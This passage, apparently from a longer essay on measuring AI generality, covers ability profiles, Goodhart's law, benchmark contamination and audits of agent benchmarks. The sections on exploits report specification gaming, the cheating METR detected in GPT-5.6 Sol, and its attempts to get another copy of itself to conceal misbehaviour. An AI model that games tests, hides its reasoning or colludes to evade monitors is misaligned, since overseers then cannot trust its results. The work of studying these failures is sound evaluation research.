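A profile of abilities can explain a failure that can't be seen from an average. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is only 2 and the question demands 4. But its average ability of 2.25 is well above the question's average demand of 1.25, so comparing the averages would suggest success.

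Zhou and colleagues built ability profiles for 15 language models, up to OpenAI's o1. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step did better on logic and quantities. More surprisingly, they also did better at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the latter.

### How well do the ratings predict success?

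The researchers trained a separate predictor for each model that takes a question's 19 numbers and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. They measured the predictor's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. Using the model's average score as the estimate also gets 0.5, because every question then has the same estimate.

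The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks they had not trained on, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. The predictors' estimated probabilities were off by about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively. A Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched them on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model it assessed, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the predictor that used ratings.

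These results support the ratings more than they support the profiles, because the predictors use a question's demands and not the 18 fitted abilities. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predict almost as well as all of them, and two pairs of scales correlate above 0.8 across the battery, so it is unclear how many separate abilities the profile measures.

The method was less reliable for the strongest models, a weakness that matters most for its future use. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for reasoning models fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still often succeeded at level 5. Ability scores above 5 are therefore extrapolated, and they depend on an artificial point in the curve fitting that assumes total failure at level 20 and carries half the weight. The best models have gained about 20 points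 on the Epoch index since o1, so the battery needs much harder questions to place them accurately.

Zhou and colleagues call their scales absolute because testing another model doesn't change the abilities already measured, whereas in factor analysis it can. The scales still depend on the people who wrote the rubrics and on GPT-4o, which applied them. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. This is probably not mainly because it rated questions by how hard they were for itself, since its successes were also the easiest to predict when the predictors didn't use its ratings.

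The battery needs to be rated only once, but a prediction for a new question requires rating that question too. The first version covers only text and has few tasks in which a system must act and adapt over many steps, so it provides little information about agents in the Animal-AI arena or on a web benchmark.

*Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Researchers have continued to build on the scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses the ratings to estimate, before a model starts to answer, the risk that it will fail. In the forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the study's secondary authors hopes to extend the method from abilities to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, and to use it in safety tests.

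A profile does not give a direct measure of generality. A model with an ability of 4 on all 18 scales is equally capable across them only if level 4 in logic is as demanding as level 4 in everyday knowledge, which depends on how the rubrics define the levels. A model with an even profile could also fail at a kind of task that none of the scales describes.

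## What changes when the score becomes a target?

A score can describe existing agents fairly well and still mislead once people choose or train agents by it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

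*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In each, people optimise a proxy in place of a goal. Here the goal is generality and the proxy is the score.

The *regressional* variant occurs whenever the score is an imperfect measure of generality. Choosing the highest scorers then also favors agents whose scores are too high for their ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Similarly, the top agent on a leaderboard is probably fairly general, but its strengths probably also happen to match the chosen tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because no proxy is exact.

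In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes agents beyond the range in which anyone has checked the score. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests correlated at 0.73 across ordinary language models, but the correlation might disappear among agents that developers trained intensively on those tests.

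The *causal* variant occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. General agents may do well at logic puzzles because they reason well, but a developer who trains an agent on puzzles can raise its average score without improving its reasoning elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

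In the *adversarial* variant, another party has its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A developer whose sales depend on a high rank has a similar incentive to raise the score by any available means.

### Picking the best of a thousand

The size of the regressional effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score S, where

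$$S = G + E$$

The score S is the sum of G, a candidate's generality, and E, an error specific to the test, such as how well the chosen tasks happen to suit that candidate. G and E follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, so S has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6. Because G and E vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score. The winner's expected generality is about 2.3, and the other half of its lead over an average candidate is error.

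Selecting by score still helps. The most general of the 1,000 candidates would have a generality of about 3.2, and the candidate with the highest score would be expected to have 71% of that. With a million candidates, the winner's score would rise to about 6.9 and its expected generality to 3.4. Halving every score would correct the overestimate without changing the ranking. Testing on more tasks would improve the choice. With four times as many tasks and errors that are independent between tasks, the error variance would fall to 1/4, and the expected generality of the winner among 1,000 candidates would rise from 2.3 to 2.9. Errors common to all the tasks, perhaps because every task uses text, would not average out.

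The score also becomes a poorer guide to differences among the leaders. It correlates with generality at 0.71 across all candidates, but at only about 0.25 among the top one in a thousand. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four possible outcomes as selection on the score becomes stricter:

| Form of the law | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| None | It rises to its maximum, and the score stays positively correlated with it |
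| Benign | It rises to its maximum, although the correlation fades to zero |
| Weak | Its expected value stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

They prove that the benign form applies when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. This holds even if the two are correlated. The expected goal among candidates above a high threshold s is then approximately

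$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Cov}(G,E)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(E) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,E)}\; s$$

For independent variables with equal variances, the fraction is 1/2, which matches the example. (The proof assumes unequal variances, but independent normal variables don't need that condition.)

### When errors have heavy tails

If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of an error above 10 is less than one in 10²³. Large errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for example, one candidate in 1,000 has an error above 10 and one in a million has an error above 100. With errors like these, a very high score is much more likely to come from one huge error than from exceptional generality.

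A few large errors can make the top score a much worse guide to generality. Suppose, in the same example, that five of the 1,000 candidates get an extra 10 points because the test questions were in their training data. The winner will almost certainly be one of these five, with a score of about 11.6 but an expected generality of only 0.8, compared with 2.3 before. With 10,000 candidates and 50 such cases, the winner's expected generality would rise to about 1.6, because all 50 get the same bonus and differences in generality help determine which one wins. If the errors were instead heavy-tailed, a larger search would bring no such recovery, because it would keep finding larger errors.

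*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal of the selected candidates returns to the population average as the threshold rises, so they are on average no better than candidates chosen at random. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the expected goal keeps rising as long as the goal has no upper limit.

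El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe what happens between these extremes when the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As selection gets stricter, the goal first improves, then gets worse, and finally returns to where it would have been without selection. For errors of this kind, they suggest that even a score with a 0.9 correlation to the goal may be safe only for picking roughly the top half of candidates, and that picking the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is rough, and the decline starts much later if the goal also has a heavy tail.

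In the strong form, selection does worse than choosing at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi demonstrate it with one example, in which the goal is always positive and the largest errors tend to go with the smallest values of the goal. The expected goal then shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{s^{\,b-1}}$$

where s is the threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 4 when b = 3 and by 8 when b = 4, so in this example lighter tails do harm faster, the opposite of what happens when errors are independent. A single constructed case can't show how common this is. But something like it could happen on a leaderboard if the agents that gained most from the choice of tasks were also the least general, as one would expect of specialists built for those tasks.

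Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors, although they doubt that errors are independent of the goal in practice. This is only indirect evidence about benchmark averages. Heavy tails are more dangerous for scores with no upper limit, such as human-normalised Atari results, than for success rates. A success rate can't exceed 100%, which limits the size of any error, but an agent can still reach 100% by memorising the answers.

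### Dividing the training effort

A developer can optimise a score by choosing among finished agents or by directing training towards it. Directing training towards the score can produce a specialist even when the score contains no error. Suppose a developer has ten units of training effort to divide between two tasks. Each unit adds either 10 points on task 1, up to a limit of 100, or 2 points on task 2.

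| What the developer maximises | Units on task 1 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Minimum | 1.67 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

To maximise the mean, the developer has to put everything into task 1, which creates an agent much like N. Maximising the minimum creates an agent like B, with equal scores, but the developer gives up 83 points on task 1 to gain 17 on task 2. The geometric mean, one of the power means, falls between the mean and the minimum.

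Changing the weights in the mean only changes which task gets all the effort. It goes to task 1 until task 2 has more than five-sixths of the weight, then switches to task 2, and the scores become 0 and 20. In practice, gains usually shrink as an agent improves, so even a developer who maximises the mean will spread the effort more. The limit of 100 has a similar effect here, because with fifteen units the last five would go to task 2.

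Maximizing the mean score gets the most points from a fixed amount of training, but the agent may fail completely on a task that needs a lot of training. Maximizing the minimum score prevents such failures, but it can use most of the training on the task where training helps least.

### Four causes of an inflated score

People often describe every suspiciously high score as "gaming the benchmark". The phrase covers at least four different things, which call for different checks:

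| Cause | How the score rises | A check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to known tasks | The developer trains on tasks very similar to those in the test | Change the tasks slightly |
| Contamination | Test questions or answers enter the training data | See whether the model can reproduce them |
| Selective publication | The developer reports only the best of several results | Record every attempt |
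| Exploit | The agent gets credit without doing what the task was meant to require | Examine what the agent did |

Overfitting and contamination affect what an agent learns, while selective publication doesn't require any change to the agent. The checks for these problems can overlap, since an agent that memorised the original answers will also do worse on altered tasks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested for overfitting by repeating an earlier study of 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been modified. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the modified tasks were harder. Kimi scored higher on both versions, so the modifications did not change the two models' ranking.

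*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence because it includes an experiment that changes the training data directly. The paper studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The researchers fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test in the style of the site's questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve performance on other tasks.

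### A case of contamination

Qin and colleagues also checked whether the training data of four base models, language models not yet adapted for conversation or agent work, contained test questions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text, any answer options and the reference answer all matched the original. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

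| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval, a programming test | Average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE dropped from first place to last. It reproduced one programming problem, including a spelling mistake in the original, which is hard to explain unless it had been trained on the text.

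The corrected averages probably understate what ERNIE can do, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 85.4% of the questions leaked and the corrected score was 14.2%. ERNIE must therefore have answered about 97% of the remaining 14.6% correctly, close to its original score of 98.6%. The same calculation for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gives about 86%, compared with 91% originally. ERNIE may be able to solve these problems, or it may have memorised some without reciting them. Its lead is untrustworthy, but the results don't establish that it is the weakest of the four.

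Contamination can also affect agents after this first stage of training. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests checked. An automatic judge found such unexplained knowledge in 9 of the 63 tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro attempted normally, compared with one task for its predecessor.

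### A case of selective publication

Chatbot Arena allowed some companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models. To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The uncertainty intervals overlapped, as expected for identical models, but a company with this access could have published only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

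The same selection calculation applies here, with random variation in users' votes as the error. The intervals extended about 21 points on either side of the score. If they were 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticise, but the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for others to repeat.

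A more serious problem for generality arises when a developer combines the best results of different models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Suppose a developer has N and a second specialist that scores 100 on task 4 and 0 on the rest. Reporting the better result on each task would give a score of 100 on all four tasks, even though neither agent achieves this alone.

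### When gains carry over to new tasks

Optimising an average does not have to produce specialists, because training on one task may improve another if the two share structure. The example with ten units of effort assumed no such effect. Suppose instead that each point gained on task 1 also adds 0.3 points on task 2. A unit of effort on task 1 then raises task 2 by 3 points, more than the 2 points gained by training on task 2 itself. Putting all the effort into task 1 gives scores of 100 and 30, which maximises both the mean and the minimum. The same division maximises both whenever each point on task 1 adds more than 0.2 points on task 2. If it adds only 0.1, the division with the highest mean leaves task 2 at 10 points, while another would bring both tasks to about 18.

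The strong correlations between language-model benchmarks are consistent with skills carrying over from one task to another, but don't prove it. Broad skill is also more likely if the training tasks are numerous and varied, because memorising each one is then harder than learning what they have in common. The test questions also have to be new, or a high score may come from memory.

Two studies suggest that many published gains reflect more than familiarity with particular questions. The first, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026), compared the rankings of 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and on paraphrases of them. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The ranking on newly written questions of the same kind still correlated with the original at 0.972.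 The method could detect serious contamination, since a model that the original researchers had deliberately trained on one of the tests fell 17 places when scored on paraphrases.

Contamination left the order almost unchanged because it affected most of these models to a similar degree. In Xiao and Cheng's simulations, rankings changed noticeably only when half of the models gained about 16 percentage points on half of the questions. By comparison, 95% of the differences they observed were below 3.5 points. The four base models that Qin and colleagues tested differed much more. The 47 models are also from older families, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. Scores on new questions of the same kind are also weak evidence of how a model would do on a different kind of task.

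*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers a wider range of tests. It estimates models' ability twice, once from nine benchmarks whose results leading developers publish and once from ten whose results they don't. If developers were tuning their models for the first group, that group should give higher estimates. The study found no statistically significant sign of this, but with so few benchmarks it could have missed a modest effect.

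Even a real gain in ability may make no difference to the people who use an agent. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers who switched to Claude Fable 5, a model with higher scores on coding benchmarks than its predecessor. The developers did not complete more work, measured by the code changes they merged into their projects, and five other model upgrades gave the same result. The main explanation given is that the older model could already do the tasks people gave it, and developers did not start giving the new model harder ones. Another suspected cause is that the benchmarks represent real work poorly. The higher scores could reflect a real improvement that would become useful only on harder tasks, but if the benchmarks do represent real work poorly, harder tasks might not reveal any improvement either.

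## How have agents earned high scores without doing the task?

Researchers in digital evolution had seen many exploits before anyone tested language models as agents. In this field, a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with small random changes, and the copies with the highest fitness produce the next generation. Fitness is often a score the researcher defines, and whatever raises it tends to spread, whether or not the researcher thought of it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of surprising results and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

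### Exploits in simulated evolution

Peter Krcah wanted to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He first defined fitness as the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well without moving. To exclude towers, he switched to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, he saw long poles with a few large blocks on top. Each pole kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which earned a high score by swinging the foot into the air.

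In Charles Ofria's experiment, the organisms, which were small programs that copied themselves, behaved differently while he was measuring them. They could copy themselves faster if they also performed certain computing tasks. Ofria was studying how they coped with a high mutation rate, and he wanted to isolate their robustness to harmful mutations by keeping their replication from speeding up. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

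Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, which should have been impossible. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms that stopped replicating when they received those inputs passed the test, then replicated quickly in the main environment. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment, but the rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Selection preserves whatever passes the test, so none of this required an intention to deceive.

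A third experiment bears directly on generality because the researchers designed it to require learning. Neural networks were supposed to learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last. Testing the networks on hundreds of new objects would not have revealed this if food and poison still alternated. The researchers removed the exploit by randomising the order.

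Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection can't show how often exploits occur. But they think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they selected.

### The boat-racing agent

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the race, yet it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

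OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, where this result would have counted as better than human. If random play earned no points, the agent's human-normalised score would have been about 120%.

The targets acted as intermediate rewards, which make a task easier to learn. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward depends only on the change in some quantity, such as the distance left to the finish, so a boat that circles back to where it started gains nothing overall.

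### Audits of agent benchmarks

Tests of language-model agents have similar faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies 17 widely used benchmarks and presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring program records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Of ten benchmarks the paper examines in detail, seven have faults in task validity and seven have faults in outcome validity.

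In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests, some of which are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The correct outcome for these requests is an unchanged booking database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

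Some later models scored below the 38% that an agent gets by doing nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but at least seven models scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. These models are obviously more capable than an agent that does nothing. If 38% of the tasks are impossible, an idle agent passes those 19 and fails the other 31. An agent that completes 15 of the possible tasks but makes a forbidden change in 15 of the impossible ones also passes 19. Separate scores would distinguish the two, since the working agent would get 15/31 on the possible tasks and 4/19 on the impossible ones, while the idle agent would get 0/31 and 19/19.

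Zhu and colleagues found errors in both directions:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Effect on scores | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Serve customers | Up to 38 points too high | Doing nothing passes impossible tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Write software | Up to 100 points too high | Agents could alter the tests |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics processors | About 31 points too high | The test inputs varied too little |
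| CVE-Bench, before revision | Attack test websites | About 33 points too high | Signs of an attack counted as success |
| WebArena | Use websites | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high | Loose text matching and an unvalidated automatic judge |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Use a computer | 28 points too low | Real websites changed after release |

These figures measure different things. An agent could gain the 100 points for SWE-Lancer without solving any tasks, but that doesn't mean any published result was obtained this way. The 31 points for KernelBench come from re-examining programs that an earlier project had reported as correct. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%) had stopped working, so an agent loses the full 28 points only if it would otherwise have solved all 13.

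Small errors can still change rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software. Agents passed 5.2% of its tasks with incorrect repairs, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places wrong. Contamination barely changed the order of older language models, but incorrect repairs may be spread less evenly between agents and so affect their order more.

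### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 gives the clearest example of how much exploits can change a headline score. The score was the 50% time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits a falling curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

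$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon. The expected success rate is 50% when t equals h, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or that it can do everything a person does in that time.

METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some runs it obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these runs:

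| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure, 270 hours or nearly seven working weeks, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The model therefore either trails Claude Mythos or is far ahead of all other models, depending only on the scoring rule.

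An invented example shows how a few runs can have such an effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It completes nine properly, fails five and cheats on six. If the six count as failures, its success rate on the long tasks is 45%, and its horizon, where a curve through the two success rates crosses 50%, is about 13 hours. If testers drop the six, the rate is 9/14, or 64%, and the horizon is 44 hours. If the six count as successes, the rate is 75% and the horizon is 256 hours, an extrapolation to sixteen times the length of the longest task.

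To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Without failures, the upper end of the estimate is unconstrained. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Its horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, METR gave a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimates were therefore becoming less precise even before cheating added to the problem.

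METR does not regard any of the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task properly, which nobody has tested. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and gives a value far outside the range that the task set can measure. Leaving these runs out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. All three methods also depend on detecting the cheating. If testers in the invented example missed two of the six cheating runs and counted the other four as failures, the horizon would be 21 hours instead of 13.

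METR judged from other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark results that OpenAI shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. The Epoch Capabilities Index also puts it roughly level with them. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Later measurements

METR published a broader update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations,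 its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks should help to bracket the abilities of the best models, but their difficulty ratings rely on estimates of how long people would take. Open-ended tasks make some exploits less likely because a person judges the result, but human scoring is slower and less consistent. The original tasks were all scored automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin gives this as one reason they are unrealistic, and argues that the graph therefore shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

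The trend may be more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is still much smaller than the factor of 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

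Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

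METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Closer checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Measures that record degrees of success still need someone to verify the results.

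### What an invalid success does to an average

An aggregation rule can't distinguish an invalid success from a real one. Suppose agent N still can't do task 4, but the task has a fault. N might get 38 points there by doing nothing, as on τ-bench's airline tasks, or a full 100 through an exploit:

| Agent and result on task 4 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
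| N, valid result of 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N, 38 by doing nothing | 84.5 | 79 | 71 | 38 |
| N, 100 by an exploit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The exploit distorts scores most under the stricter rules. These rank B above N when N's score reflects its failure, but the exploit raises N's minimum by 100 points and its arithmetic mean by only 25. Even the 38 points for doing nothing put N ahead of B under the geometric and harmonic means. A tester who uses a strict rule to penalise specialists therefore has more reason to check each agent's successes on the tasks it finds hardest.

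Exploits can also make an agent look general. If one piece of software scores every task in a suite, a single fault in it can give an agent full marks on all of them, as could have happened with SWE-Lancer. The agent's scores are then perfectly even, like an ideal generalist's, even though it has completed no tasks. Adding more tasks scored by the same software doesn't help, because they share the fault. An agent that exploits a fault in only one category gains less, but the average doesn't show where the gain came from.

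### Checks for invalid successes

The easiest check is a do-nothing baseline, in which testers run an agent that takes no action and see which tasks it passes. This would have exposed the fault in τ-bench's airline tasks before anyone published a score, but it can't detect an exploit that requires the agent to do something. WebArena's loose text matching, for example, gave credit for replies that contained irrelevant material along with the right answer.

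Implausible results can also reveal an exploit. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a system for stopping aircraft on a carrier and got near-perfect solutions almost immediately. The solutions created forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero. Zhu and colleagues found one of the faults in CVE-Bench after agents repeatedly passed the same check in trial runs. They also advise testers to investigate agents that succeed only on difficult tasks, because this pattern may indicate a shortcut. On an agent characteristic curve, such an agent's success rate would rise with difficulty instead of falling. Looking for implausible results does not detect exploits that produce plausible scores.

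The record of a run can reveal how the agent got its result, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues. People can't read every run of a large test, so testers increasingly have a language model do it. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Such a review depends on the model writing its reasoning openly. METR praises OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol to make its reasoning look acceptable, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

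*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* also compares ways of finding faulty tasks in τ-bench's airline section. One method used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as second graders. Each model received the full record of a failed run, the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. A model could blame the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably satisfied the customer. This method can recover successes that the scoring program missed, but it cannot find invalid successes unless testers also give the graders passed runs.

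A second judge can also make mistakes. On some WebArena tasks with no valid answer, the language model acting as judge accepted an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask benchmark designers to publish evidence of how often an automatic judge agrees with people and with itself. Agreement between two judges doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a weakness.

Nobody knows how many invalid successes these checks miss. In an experiment by METR (2026), agents pursued a second task alongside their official one, and a monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. METR also warns that a future model might show fewer faults only because it has become better at avoiding detection. In some incidents, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A lower rate of detected cheating therefore indicates less cheating only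 if testers have separate evidence that their checks still work on the new model. The rate also depends on the instructions and software that testers give the agent, so two models' rates are comparable only under the same conditions.

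## How do evolutionary methods select agents without one fitness number?

When fitness in simulated evolution is a total or an average, it has the same weaknesses as any other single score. But each generation needs many parents, and they don't all have to be selected by the same standard. Several methods select different parents by different standards instead of adding the results up.

### Lexicase selection

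Genetic programming evolves computer programs by copying, mutating and recombining them. Each program runs on a set of training cases, which are inputs with known correct outputs, and its error on a case is the distance between its output and the correct one. A common way to choose a parent is tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and takes the one with the lowest total error. Lexicase selection never computes a total. It chooses each parent as follows:

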